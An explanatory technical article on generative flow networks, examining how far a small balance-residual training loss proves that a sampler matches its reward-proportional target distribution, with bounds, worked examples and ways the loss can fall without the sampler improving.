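# Reusing a Training Loss as an Evaluation Signal for Inference Faithfulness

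## What a balance residual is and the two jobs it does

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object one step at a time and, if training succeeds, produces each possible object with probability proportional to its score. The object can be a molecule, a graph, a piece of text or a scientific hypothesis. Researchers at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, proposed the method in 2021. It suits problems with too many possible objects to list, where the user wants many good candidates, sampled in proportion to their scores, and not just the best one.

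The literature calls the score the reward and writes it R(x), a positive number for each finished object x. Dividing each reward by Z, the sum of the rewards of all objects, gives the target distribution. For a hypothesis, the reward is usually its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it, which makes the target distribution the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, applied the method to causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which. Several graphs can explain the same observations equally well but imply very different causal conclusions, so acting on one arbitrary pick could be unsafe. Deleu aimed to represent the uncertainty over all of them.

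A sampler is faithful when the distribution of its finished objects matches the target distribution. Faithfulness is agreement with the reward, not with the world, so if the prior or the likelihood is wrong, a perfectly faithful sampler will produce wrong hypotheses in exactly the proportions set by the reward.

It is hard to find out whether a trained GFlowNet is faithful. Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) wrote in *When do GFlowNets learn the right distribution?* that when and whether these networks learn the target distribution "remains underexplored". Faithfulness matters for safety if people plan to rely on the samples, as they would under the Scientist AI proposal for systems that explain observations without pursuing goals. Much of the day-to-day evidence about faithfulness comes from the balance residual, which training also pushes towards zero.

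### Building an object, and taking it apart

*GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple test problem on a square grid as its running example. The sampler starts in the corner cell (0,0). At each step it moves further into the grid or stops, and the cell where it stops is the finished object. Every cell has a fixed reward, with the highest near the corners. A trajectory is the sequence of steps from start to stop.

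The forward policy, $P_F$, gives the probability of each possible next step from the current state. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory τ gives $P_F(\tau)$, the probability that the sampler follows that exact path. Faithfulness depends on the probability of ending at x by any path, written $P_\top(x)$. This is the sum of $P_F(\tau)$ over every trajectory that ends at x, and there may be many. If each move on the grid raises one coordinate by one, 3,060 trajectories lead to the cell (14,4). If a causal graph with ten arrows is drawn one arrow at a time in any order, 3,628,800 trajectories lead to it.

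*Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives this intractable sum as the reason for introducing a second policy. This backward policy, $P_B$, starts from a finished object $x$ and gives the probability of each way to undo the last step, then the one before it, back to the empty state. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory $\tau$ gives $P_B(\tau \mid x)$. For a given $x$, these values add up to one over all trajectories that end at $x$, since taking the object apart must follow one of them. Practitioners commonly either fix the backward policy to be uniform or train it together with the forward one (Hu, Chen and colleagues, *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, 2026).

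### The trajectory residual

The name "flow network" comes from picturing water in pipes. A total amount Z enters at the empty state, splits at every choice, and arrives at the finished objects. In a correct network, the amount that arrives at each finished object x is R(x).

This gives two ways to work out how much water runs along a single trajectory. Counting from the front, it is the total times the share that the forward policy sends that way. Counting from the back, it is the amount that should arrive at x times the share that the backward policy attributes to that route. Nobody knows the true total, so the network carries a learned estimate of it, $\hat Z$. The trajectory residual is the log of the ratio between the two counts:

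$$\delta(\tau) = \log \frac{\hat Z \, P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\, P_B(\tau \mid x)}$$

A residual of zero means that the two counts agree, 0.69 means that the front count is twice the back count, and −0.69 means that it is half. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) describes a trajectory with a negative residual as under-allocated, because the forward policy gives it too little probability relative to the reward and the current $\hat Z$. Training squares the residual, which removes the sign.

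*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer et al., 2022; cited in older papers under the name Malkin) introduced this version. Its justification is a short proof that starts by assuming the residual is zero on every trajectory.

1. Then $\hat Z\, P_F(\tau) = R(x)\, P_B(\tau \mid x)$ for every trajectory τ that ends at x.
2. Sum both sides over all trajectories that end at x. The backward probabilities add up to one, which leaves $\hat Z\, P_\top(x) = R(x)$.
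3. Sum over all objects. The probabilities $P_\top(x)$ add up to one, so $\hat Z$ equals the sum of all rewards, which is Z, and therefore $P_\top(x) = R(x)/Z$.

The sampler is then exactly faithful, and the learned total is exactly right, although nobody computed either directly. The proof depends on the word "every" in its premise, because step 2 requires all the trajectories into x and step 3 requires all the objects.

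Zero residuals everywhere imply faithful sampling, but a faithful sampler can still have nonzero residuals. This happens when $\hat Z$ is off or when the backward policy splits credit among the routes to an object differently from how the forward policy uses them. If an object has two routes and the sampler reaches it by each half the time, while a fixed backward policy assigns them 90% and 10%, the object can be sampled at exactly the right frequency with a residual of −0.59 on the first route and 1.61 on the second.

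### State, step and sub-trajectory versions

In the flow picture, the same comparison can be made at other scales, and papers report the result as "the loss" whichever scale they use. In each version below, the reward replaces the flow for any finished object.

The state-level version, flow matching, compares what flows into a state s with what flows out of it:

$$\delta(s) = \log \frac{\sum_{u} F(u \to s)}{\sum_{v} F(s \to v)}$$

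Here F(u → s) is the learned flow along the step from u to s, u runs over the states that lead to s, and v runs over the states that s leads to.

The step-level version, detailed balance, goes back to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021). It uses a learned flow F(s) through each state, and compares the forward and backward counts for a single step from s to s′:

$$\delta(s \to s') = \log \frac{F(s)\, P_F(s' \mid s)}{F(s')\, P_B(s \mid s')}$$

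The sub-trajectory version does this for any stretch of a trajectory, from state $s_m$ to state $s_n$:

$$\delta(s_m \to \dots \to s_n) = \log \frac{F(s_m) \prod_{i=m}^{n-1} P_F(s_{i+1} \mid s_i)}{F(s_n) \prod_{i=m}^{n-1} P_B(s_i \mid s_{i+1})}$$

*Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023) proposed training on this last form. A stretch of one step gives detailed balance, and a stretch that covers the whole trajectory gives trajectory balance, with the flow through the empty state serving as $\hat Z$. Whitammer and colleagues had found that the state-level and step-level losses pass reward information back through long trajectories inefficiently. The trajectory-level loss reaches every step at once, but its gradients are noisier. Training on stretches of all lengths, with an adjustable weight on the longer ones,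 was meant as a compromise between the two.

The versions are not interchangeable as evidence, so a loss figure means little unless one knows which version produced it. Residuals add up along a path. When the step residuals of a stretch are summed, the flows through the intermediate states cancel, leaving the residual of the whole stretch. Errors can therefore offset each other. If the learned flow through an intermediate state is too high, the residual of the step into that state is too low, and the residual of the step out of it is too high by the same amount. *R$^2$ Flow* (2026) shows that zero residual on every sub-trajectory implies zero on every step and every complete trajectory, but that zero on the complete trajectories alone still allows the internal flows to be wrong. This error does not harm the samples. Errors in the same direction are more of a worry because they accumulate.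 Ten steps that are each off by 0.1 give a trajectory residual of 1, so the squared residual can be 0.01 for each step but 1 for the trajectory. Some papers, including that of Hu and colleagues, also multiply the square by one half.

### The training loss and the evidence

The residual's first job is to train the network. The procedure draws some trajectories and adjusts the weights to reduce their average squared residual, which is called the balance loss. Madan and colleagues draw the trajectories mostly from the forward policy, mixed with a small share of random steps so that every path has some chance of appearing.

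Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that, when the trajectories come from the sampler itself, the average gradient of the squared residual with respect to the forward policy is twice the gradient of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. This divergence compares the distribution of trajectories that the sampler produces with the distribution that a faithful sampler would produce with the same backward policy. Each training step therefore moves the forward policy towards the target, on average. But the divergence is an average over what the sampler produces, so an object that the sampler almost never builds contributes almost nothing to it directly, and the residual can be useful for training while still being a poor measure of what the sampler gets wrong.

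The second job, serving as that inventory, is a small step from the first. The training algorithm of Whitammer and colleagues already uses the loss to judge that training is complete, since it runs until a running average of the loss has converged. Their experiments also measured the error against the known target distribution and the correlation with reward on held-out objects. Holeczek and colleagues interviewed GFlowNet developers at Mila and found that the standard way to assess a training run is to log metrics such as losses and rewards on a tracking platform. One of the developers' aims was to find high-reward regions that the network models accurately, "as indicated by low training loss". They also wanted to check directly that sampling is proportional to reward, so they did not trust the loss alone. But the loss is always available, while the direct checks take extra work.

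The balance residual is attractive as an evaluation signal because training already computes it, and its formula needs only the reward of one object, two products of probabilities and the learned $\hat Z$. A direct comparison with the target distribution needs the true $Z$, and an exact value of $P_\top(x)$ needs an enormous sum over trajectories. A theorem also guarantees that if the residual is zero on every trajectory, the sampler matches the target distribution. Most convenient metrics in machine learning, such as the average reward of the samples, have no such guarantee and can look excellent on a sampler that is badly wrong.

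In practice, a developer never has a zero residual on every trajectory, only a small average over some of them. Dall'Antonia and colleagues therefore call the expected loss a "surrogate" for correctness, and zero expected loss identifies the faithful sampler only if every trajectory has some chance of being drawn. Hu and colleagues put the condition in terms of coverage, saying that a small loss is informative when the training samples cover the places where the forward and backward flows disagree.

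### Four objects

A small example shows what can go wrong. Four objects, A, B, C and D, have rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, so Z = 10. Each object has a single trajectory, so every backward probability is one. The learned $\hat Z$ is exactly right, and the sampler gives A and B the correct probabilities but swaps the probabilities of C and D.

| Object | Reward | Target probability | Sampler's probability | Residual | Squared residual |
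|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.48 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The residual is log(10 × 0.1 / 2) = log ½ for C and log(10 × 0.2 / 1) = log 2 for D. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. If the objects are hypotheses, the sampler makes D twice as probable as C when the reward makes it half as probable.

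The balance loss of this sampler depends on which trajectories are included and how they are weighted, even though the sampler and its error stay the same. The loss is 0.24 when the four trajectories have equal weight, 0.14 when they are weighted by how often the sampler produces them, and exactly zero when it is computed from a log that happens to contain only A and B.

The loss can also be high when the sampler is faithful. If the sampler were perfectly faithful but $\hat Z$ were 20 instead of 10, every residual would be log 2, and the loss would be 0.48 under any weighting. That is twice the equal-weight loss of the sampler that got C and D wrong, so someone choosing between the two networks by their loss would choose the unfaithful one.

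With only four objects, a log is unlikely to miss both C and D. The faulty sampler produces A or B 70% of the time, so ten independent draws would miss the other two in about 3% of cases. In real problems, logs can be expected to miss objects. Madan and colleagues report that in nearly all of their test domains, the number of possible finished objects was many orders of magnitude larger than the number of states visited in training. The visits are also uneven. In an illustration from *Avoid What You Know*, a GFlowNet that explores by taking occasional random steps may keep drawing from a region it already approximates well while misrepresenting other regions of high probability. In the four-object example, this would correspond to a log made up mostly of A's and B's.

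## How much a small residual proves

When a sampler's residuals are small but not zero, how far it can be from the target depends heavily on whether the largest residual is small or only the average is.

### If every residual is small

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, proved a bound for a sampler whose trajectory residuals all lie between −c and c, so that no squared residual exceeds c². With π(x) for the target probability R(x)/Z, the total variation distance satisfies

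$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\top, \pi) \le 1 - e^{-2c}$$

The proof is the argument for zero residuals with inequalities in place of equalities.

1. On every trajectory, the front count $\hat Z\,P_F(\tau)$ lies between $e^{-c}$ and $e^{c}$ times the back count $R(x)\,P_B(\tau \mid x)$.
2. Over all trajectories, the front counts sum to $\hat Z$ and the back counts sum to Z. The learned total is therefore within a factor $e^{c}$ of the true one.
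3. Each trajectory then has at least $e^{-2c}$ times the probability that a faithful sampler with the same backward policy would give it. One factor of $e^{-c}$ comes from the residual and one from the error in $\hat Z$.
4. Summing over the trajectories into x gives $P_\top(x) \ge e^{-2c}\,\pi(x)$. The two distributions overlap in at least $e^{-2c}$ of their mass, and the total variation distance is the part that does not overlap.

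At c = 0.1 the bound is 0.18, which is loose because the last two steps use only the lower inequality. Using both inequalities lowers the worst case to about 0.05, which occurs with two objects of nearly equal reward when one has a residual of 0.1 and the other −0.1. In the four-object example, where the sampler swapped C and D, the largest residual is log 2, so the bound is 0.75, while the actual distance is 0.1.

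For the state-level and step-level losses, the same argument has to go through the trajectory residual, which can be as large as L times the step residual, where L is the maximum trajectory length. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\top, \pi) \le 1 - e^{-2Lc}$$

With c = 0.1 and L = 20 this is 0.98, which rules out almost nothing, since the distance can never exceed 1.

Loose proof technique accounts for only a little of that. Suppose a sampler builds one of two objects, each in 20 steps, and the first step determines which one. The first object should appear 12% of the time and the second 88%, but the sampler reverses these percentages. The trajectory residuals are 2 and −2. The learned flows through the intermediate states can spread these evenly over the 20 steps, so that each step residual is 0.1 or −0.1. The step-level loss, which squares these residuals, would then be 0.01, while the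 total variation distance would be 0.76.

Lei and colleagues' bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.05 only if every squared trajectory residual is below about 0.00066. With a step-level loss and 20 steps, every squared step residual has to be below about 0.0000016.

### If only the average is small

Training logs record averages, and an average doesn't directly show how bad the worst trajectory is. Hu and colleagues proved a bound that starts from the average and measures error by the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The ordinary divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so the symmetric version adds the two directions. The sum is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. It grows large when one distribution almost never produces something that the other produces often.

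For trajectory residuals, the theorem reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\top \| \pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| P_\top) \;\le\; c_\nu \sqrt{C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\delta(\tau)^2\right]}$$

Here μ is the training distribution, and the expectation is the mean squared residual under it. (The ½ in Hu and colleagues' loss cancels a 2 in their version of the formula.) The other two quantities come from comparing the sampler with a faithful sampler that has the same backward policy. $c_\nu$ is the sum, over all trajectories, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two samplers assign, and it is at most 2. Dividing each absolute difference by $c_\nu$ gives a distribution ν concentrated on the trajectories where the samplers disagree. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of ν(τ)/μ(τ) over all trajectories. It is infinite if μ assigns zero probability to a trajectory on which the samplers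 disagree.

The proof bounds the divergence between the two samplers' trajectories, which is at least as large as the divergence between their finished objects. The symmetric divergence between trajectories is the sum of the probability differences, each multiplied by the log ratio of the two probabilities. That log ratio is the residual plus a constant, log(Z/$\hat Z$), and the constant drops out because the probability differences add up to zero. An error in the learned total therefore doesn't loosen this bound, whereas it loosens the bound of Lei and colleagues by a factor of $e^{c}$. What remains is $c_\nu$ times the average absolute residual under ν. The root mean square is at least as large as that average, and the factor C accounts for measuring it under μ instead of ν.

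The table gives the bound for a root-mean-square residual of 0.1, with $c_\nu$ at its maximum of 2. The last column uses Pinsker's inequality to convert the bound to total variation.

| Coverage ratio C | Bound on symmetric KL | Implied bound on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Infinite | None | None |

A ratio of 1 is an ideal case in which training samples trajectories exactly in proportion to the disagreement. If the ratio is above 400, the implied bound on total variation exceeds 1 and therefore rules nothing out.

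In the four-object example, if the four trajectories have equal weight, C is 2 and the bound is 0.139, which is exactly the sampler's symmetric divergence. If the trajectories come from the sampler itself, C is 5 and the bound is 0.17. If the log contains only A and B, C is infinite, so the theorem gives no bound even though the loss is zero.

Nobody can compute C for a real problem, because it requires the faithful sampler's probability for every trajectory, which requires Z, and then a maximum over all trajectories. Anyone who had ν and $c_\nu$ would not need the bound, because half of $c_\nu$ is the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions. Hu and colleagues accept that ν is infeasible in practice and use the theorem to explain when training works.

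Estimating C from samples is no safer, because C depends on the trajectories that training rarely draws. Suppose one object should make up 10% of the output, but the sampler produces it once in a million draws. The sampler produces all other objects in the right proportions, and $\hat Z$ has settled at 90% of the true total. If each object has one trajectory, the mean squared residual over the sampler's own output is about 0.00014, while the coverage ratio is about 500,000. Nine times out of ten, a log of 100,000 draws would not contain the object, and the loss in that log would be practically zero.

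Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, took a different approach and found a similar dependence, with the number of training samples needed growing in proportion to the largest ratio of target probability to sampling probability. Yu analysed losses other than the usual squared log ratio, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the result supports the general point about coverage but not any particular number.

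### A nearly faithful sampler with an enormous loss

The bounds hold in only one direction. Lei and colleagues use a simple tree to show that a sampler can be almost perfect and still have an arbitrarily large loss on some trajectory. Every leaf of the tree is an object with reward 1, and the sampler assigns the correct flow to every leaf except one, which receives only a tiny fraction ε of its correct flow. They think of this leaf as a newly discovered object whose reward the network has not yet learned.

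With ten levels of three-way choices, the tree has 3^10 = 59,049 leaves. If ε is one in a million, the total variation distance is about 1/59,049, or 0.00002. The squared residual on the trajectory to the neglected leaf is (log ε)², about 191, and all other residuals are zero. If that trajectory appears in a batch of 32, the batch size Lei and colleagues used, the average loss is about 6.

They also prove a general version for a network that has fitted one reward function and is then evaluated on another with some reward added. The total variation distance is at most the added reward's share of the new total. The largest loss depends on the object whose reward has grown by the largest factor, however little that object contributes to the total.

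In their experiments, a batch's loss was often concentrated on one trajectory, and more so on harder tasks. A spike in the loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the sampler is bad. It may even be a good sign if the cause is an object the network had been missing.

### Equal residuals, unequal damage

The position of a residual matters as well as its size. Silva and colleagues start from a perfectly balanced network and add an extra amount of flow, a, through one state. They send it on to one of that state's children and down to the objects below. If D is the set of objects reachable from the child, the damage satisfies

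$$\frac{a}{Z+a}\Big(1-\sum_{x\in D}\pi(x)\Big) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_\top,\pi) \;\le\; \frac{a}{Z+a}\Big(1-\min_{x\in D}\pi(x)\Big)$$

The fraction in front is the extra flow's share of the new total. A residual is the log of a ratio and gives no information about that share.

In the tree with 59,049 equal leaves, suppose the flow into one of the three first branches is double what it should be, and the excess spreads evenly over the leaves below. With the learned flows correct everywhere else, a single step has a residual of log 2, or 0.69, and the total variation distance is 0.17. If instead the flow into a single leaf is double what it should be, one step again has a residual of 0.69, but the distance is 0.00002, about ten thousand times smaller. An average that weights every step equally is the same for both samplers.

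Silva and colleagues found that the step-level loss was uneven early in training, with the first steps dominating it when the objects were sets or evolutionary trees. When they divided each step's squared residual by the number of objects still reachable after the step, training converged faster on those two tasks and about as fast as before on two others. Lei and colleagues later used the same weighting as a baseline and got poor results. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 cells to a side, its summed absolute error was 1.88 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.28 for the unweighted loss. The theorem explains why uniform weights measure damage poorly, but it has not yielded weights that work on every task.

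### Flat loss curves

A flat loss curve shows that the current procedure can no longer reduce the loss, but the result may still be far from the target.

Silva and colleagues tested a GFlowNet that uses a graph neural network, as many GFlowNets that generate graphs do. Such a network describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. In a graph of eight nodes where every node has three neighbours, it cannot distinguish between the nodes or between the places where a new edge could go. Starting from a graph of this kind, adding one edge leads to an object with reward 0.1, and adding a different one instead leads to an object with reward 0.9. The network has to give both the same probability. Its error, which for these rewards is the total variation distance, stayed at 0.4 throughout training.

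The policy cannot improve here, but training on the trajectory loss would still move $\hat Z$, which would settle at 0.6 although the true total is 1. The residuals would then be log 3 and −log 3, and the loss would stay at 1.21 with a gradient of exactly zero.

The problem extends beyond this example. Silva and colleagues prove that, when the construction steps form a tree, no standard graph network can be faithful if two steps it cannot distinguish lead to different total rewards. For objects that are themselves trees, they show that at least one way of building them lets such networks represent any target. In the failing example, the network learned the 0.1 and 0.9 correctly once they gave it a description of the graph that each step would produce.

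Hu and colleagues give a general account of what gets stuck. A small change in the weights can shift the residuals only in certain combined patterns, because the same weights affect many trajectories. The current residuals therefore split into a part that some small change in the weights could reduce, and a remainder that is perpendicular to every available pattern under the training distribution. The remainder contributes nothing to the gradient. If $\epsilon_\mu$ is the largest root-mean-square size of this remainder over the allowed weights, then

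$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\top \| \pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| P_\top) \;\le\; c_\nu\left(\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon_\mu + \frac{M}{\lambda}\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|\right)$$

The constant M is an upper bound on how strongly the residuals respond to the weights, and λ is a lower bound on how strongly the reducible part affects the gradient. When the gradient reaches zero, only the first term remains. In the graph example, the whole residual is remainder, so $\epsilon_\mu$ is log 3. The bound is 0.88, which is exactly the symmetric divergence between the sampler and the target.

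Hu and colleagues prove that the remainder is always zero for a tabular model, which has a separate adjustable number for every choice. If coverage is finite and their other conditions hold, a flat loss then means that the sampler is faithful. Practical GFlowNets are neural networks because a table would be too large, and the size of their remainder is generally unknown.

The stuck graph network would have a loss of 1.21, so someone who looked at the level of the curve as well as its slope could see that something was wrong. Lei and colleagues report a case in which a smooth curve was more misleading. On a four-dimensional grid with 32 cells to a side, samplers trained with the trajectory and state-level losses typically settled on one high-reward region. Their summed absolute error was 1.875 in all five runs. The grid has 16 high-reward corners, and a sampler confined to one of them would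 score 2 × 15/16, which is also 1.875. Yet training was smoother than on the smaller grid, where the samplers kept finding new corners and ended up closer to the target. Each loss curve comes from a single run, but the errors are too consistent across runs to be an accident.

A lower loss can also accompany worse sampling. In long runs on RNA sequences, the standard trajectory loss kept falling while the sampler became less likely to find new high-reward sequences. A modified training method from Lei and colleagues kept finding such sequences but had a higher loss late in training, which the researchers attribute to those discoveries.

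### Why the residual is still better than most proxies

Still, a comparison with average reward gives a good reason to use the residual as evidence. In the four-object example, a faithful sampler has an average reward of 3. A sampler that produces only A has the highest possible average, 4, but its total variation distance from the target is 0.6, so maximizing average reward here makes the sampler unfaithful.

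A sampler is faithful if its residual is zero on every trajectory, and Lei and colleagues' bound shows that it is close to faithful if its residuals are all close to zero. Optimizing the residual harder is therefore harmless as long as the optimization covers every trajectory. The weakness is that the residual may still be large on trajectories that no one measured. Evaluators can concentrate on where the residual was computed, whereas with average reward they have to doubt the metric itself.

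Even this argument holds only if the loss contains the right equations. Some GFlowNet variants supply extra reward information at intermediate steps, and Silva and colleagues analyse implementations of these that do not tie the flow at each finished object to its reward. The loss can then be zero on every step even though the sampler's distribution is proportional to the reward multiplied by an arbitrary learned factor. They have reason to think that some published experiments used such implementations.

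### What the log would have to contain

A typical training log has one number per update, the average loss over a batch. Lei and colleagues' bound needs the maximum over all trajectories, including those that no batch contained. The average can be 0.01 even when one trajectory in ten thousand has a squared residual of 100, which is large enough to make the bound useless. They call checking every trajectory intractable and instead offer a certificate based on random samples. In its full form, the certificate requires samples from the target distribution.

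The log also has to record how the code computed the loss. Whether a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a ceiling of 0.18 or 0.98 depends on the version of the loss and the trajectory length. Some implementations cap large losses to keep training stable, and a low capped loss does not limit the true residuals. Others add a small constant to the flows on both sides of the ratio, which moves the ratio towards one. Lei and colleagues show that, for trajectory residuals, this multiplies their bound by 1 + Δ/Z, where Δ is the total flow added over all trajectories. If Δ is five times Z, the ceiling of 0.18 rises above 1. Δ can easily get that large when the code adds a tiny constant for each of a vast number of trajectories.

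Hu and colleagues' first bound can use an average, but it must be the exact expectation under the training distribution. A batch gives only an estimate, and a smoothed loss curve combines batches from a distribution that may have shifted between them. The coverage ratio does not appear in any log. Their second bound also needs $\epsilon_\mu$, M and λ. In their conclusion, they write that coverage, the gradient conditions and the control of moving distributions still need to be verified in practice, particularly for neural networks.

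## How training can lower the residual without improving the sampler

The balance loss depends on the choice of trajectories and formula. If either changes during a project, the loss can fall while the sampler stays the same or gets worse.

### Moving the observations

Training trajectories usually come from the network itself, so a change in its weights θ also changes which trajectories turn up. Write $\mu_\theta$ for a training distribution of this kind. The expected loss is the sum of $\mu_\theta(\tau)\,\delta_\theta(\tau)^2$ over all trajectories. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms, and the identity $\nabla\mu = \mu\,\nabla\log\mu$ turns each of them into an average over draws from $\mu_\theta$:

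$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\theta}\!\left[\delta_\theta^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\,\delta_\theta^2\right]}_{\text{correcting}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\theta}\!\left[\delta_\theta^2\,\nabla_\theta\log\mu_\theta\right]}_{\text{avoiding}}$$

Dall'Antonia and colleagues use this formula to separate two ways of lowering the loss. The correcting term shrinks the residuals on the trajectories that training draws. The avoiding term leaves the residuals unchanged but makes training draw high-residual trajectories less often.

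In the four-object example, the sampler that swapped C and D has a loss of 0.24 when all four objects have equal weight. With weights of 0.45 for A and B and 0.05 for C and D, the loss drops to 0.048, although the sampler has not changed and its total variation distance from the target is still 0.1. If the weights were adjustable, the avoiding term would cause this shift by itself. It raises the weight of objects whose loss is below the average and lowers the weight of the others until the loss is close to zero.

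When the sampler supplies its own training trajectories, the avoiding term also changes the sampler and can make it worse. In a simple case, each object has a single trajectory and its own adjustable log-weight, and the sampler is balanced on every object except a rare one that it produces too seldom. If the rare object has residual δ, the correcting term pushes its log-weight up in proportion to 2|δ|, and the avoiding term pushes it down in proportion to δ². The downward push is stronger once |δ| exceeds 2, so an object produced at less than about 14% of the correct rate becomes rarer still, and the loss falls as the object disappears. In a test with two trajectories, Dall'Antonia and colleagues found that following the full gradient failed to reach the balanced solution.

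Standard training omits the term that would reward the policy for avoiding errors, because each update treats the trajectories as if they came from a fixed distribution. The distribution still changes between updates, since the next batch comes from the updated policy.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example using a chain of 100 states. At each state the sampler either stops or moves on. Stopping at the first or last state earns a reward of 101 and stopping at any other earns 1, so the last state should receive about a third of the samples. The untrained sampler stops with probability one half at every state, so its chance of reaching the last state is about $10^{-30}$. Early training then favours stopping at the first state, which makes long trajectories even less likely. Ordinary training discovered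 the last state only after about 190,000 trajectories and had not converged after 200,000. A sampler that fitted the other 99 states perfectly but almost never reached the last one would have a loss near zero on its own output, even though its total variation distance from the target distribution would be 0.34.

Their grid experiments suggest that the chain is not an isolated case. They trained on the sampler's own trajectories, using two-dimensional grids with a high-reward region near each of the four corners, and reported the error after training. If that error is an average per cell, it adds up to 1.50 at every grid size they tried, from 32 to 144 cells per side. The worst possible score is 2, and a sampler that produced only one of the four corners would score exactly 1.50. Results barely differed across the three random seeds.

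As a remedy, Malek and colleagues train a second GFlowNet whose reward is the original reward plus a multiple of the first network's loss. The second network therefore tends to sample trajectories that the first has fitted badly. Training on a mixture of both networks' trajectories reduced the summed error to between 0.05 and 0.14.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues get a similar effect from a single network by reversing the sign of the avoiding term. Reversing it everywhere also reinforces objects that the sampler already produces too often, so they apply the reversed term only where the residual is negative. On a target shaped like two concentric rings, their method reached an estimated total variation distance of 0.11, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training with the same number of updates.

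Samplers that look for errors help training but make the loss hard to interpret. In the four-object example, the loss rises to 0.43 if C and D each have a weight of 0.45. The same faulty sampler can therefore have a loss of 0.048 or 0.43, depending on how the trajectories are chosen. A run with an error-seeking sampler may have a higher loss than an ordinary run and still be much closer to the target.

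Exploration schedules can lower the residual without improving the sampler. Some training runs gradually reduce ε, the share of random steps mixed in for exploration. In the rings task, where each trajectory has 30 steps, about 96% of trajectories contain at least one random step at ε = 0.1, but only 26% do at ε = 0.01. Random steps tend to lead into regions that the network has fitted poorly, so the loss would probably fall as ε falls even if the network's weights were frozen. Dall'Antonia and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping ε constant. A developer who tunes ε to lower the training loss is doing manually what the avoiding term does, which is to keep trajectories away from poorly fitted regions.

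Replay buffers, which store past trajectories for reuse, shift the loss's weighting towards the trajectories they favour. For their RNA task, Lei and colleagues used a 1,000-entry buffer that prioritized high rewards. In the four-object example, a buffer of the two highest-reward objects would hold only A and B, and the loss measured on it would be zero. Reuse also lets the network memorize the stored trajectories, which lowers the loss on them.

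### Changing what the loss measures

Large residuals can destabilize training, and several common remedies change the number that goes into the log. Lei and colleagues study one they call reference flow, an extra amount r(τ) that the loss adds to both counts:

$$\delta_r(\tau) = \log\frac{\hat Z\,P_F(\tau) + r(\tau)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x) + r(\tau)}$$

The small constants that some implementations add are a special case. If the padded residual lies between −c and c on every trajectory, and Δ is again the total added flow, the bound becomes

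$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\top,\pi) \le \left(1-e^{-2c}\right)\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{Z}\right)$$

The factor on the left is the familiar bound, now applied to padded flows that total Z + Δ. All of the permitted error could fall on the real flow, which totals only Z, so the guarantee weakens by a factor of (Z + Δ)/Z.

The table shows what happens to the sampler that swapped C and D, whose actual distance from the target is 0.1 throughout.

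| Flow added to both counts | Loss at equal weights | Bound on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 1 for every object | 0.082 | 0.78 |
| 10 for every object | 0.0038 | 0.80 |
| 8.5 for C and D only | 0.005 | 0.49 |

Adding 10 everywhere cuts the loss by a factor of more than 60 and makes the bound slightly worse. The row with 8.5 follows Lei and colleagues' method, which adds just enough flow to each trajectory to keep its residual under a ceiling c, here 0.1. The bound improves because trajectories that were already balanced receive no padding. But the padded loss cannot exceed c², however bad the sampler is. Only Δ now provides evidence about the sampler, so a padded loss reported without Δ is no evidence of faithfulness.

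Lei and colleagues track this quantity. They rewrite Δ/Z as the average of r(τ) divided by the back count, $R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)$, over draws from the target distribution. Estimating that average requires samples from the target, which the GFlowNet was supposed to provide.

A fixed constant is simpler but usually worse. Lei and colleagues warn that even a constant as small as the lowest possible reward can make the guarantee empty. On their four-dimensional grid with 32 cells to a side, the lowest reward is 0.00001. More than $10^{71}$ trajectories lead to the far corner alone, so adding 0.00001 to each of them would add more than $10^{66}$ to a real total of about 41,000.

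A hard cap on each trajectory's loss interferes with training as well as measurement. A trajectory whose loss exceeds the cap contributes a constant, which has zero gradient, so training stops correcting the trajectories with the largest residuals. Clipping the gradient, as Lei and colleagues did for every method they compared, limits the size of each update without changing the loss formula.

Reweighting can hide the errors that matter most. Silva and colleagues weighted each step in inverse proportion to the number of objects still reachable, with the weights summing to one on each trajectory. In the earlier tree with 59,049 leaves, doubling the correct flow into one of the three first branches gives a total variation distance of 0.17. On a trajectory through that branch, the unweighted step-level loss is 0.048. The weighted loss is only 0.000016, because the first step leaves 19,683 objects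 reachable and so gets almost no weight. A weighted loss value therefore cannot be compared with an unweighted one.

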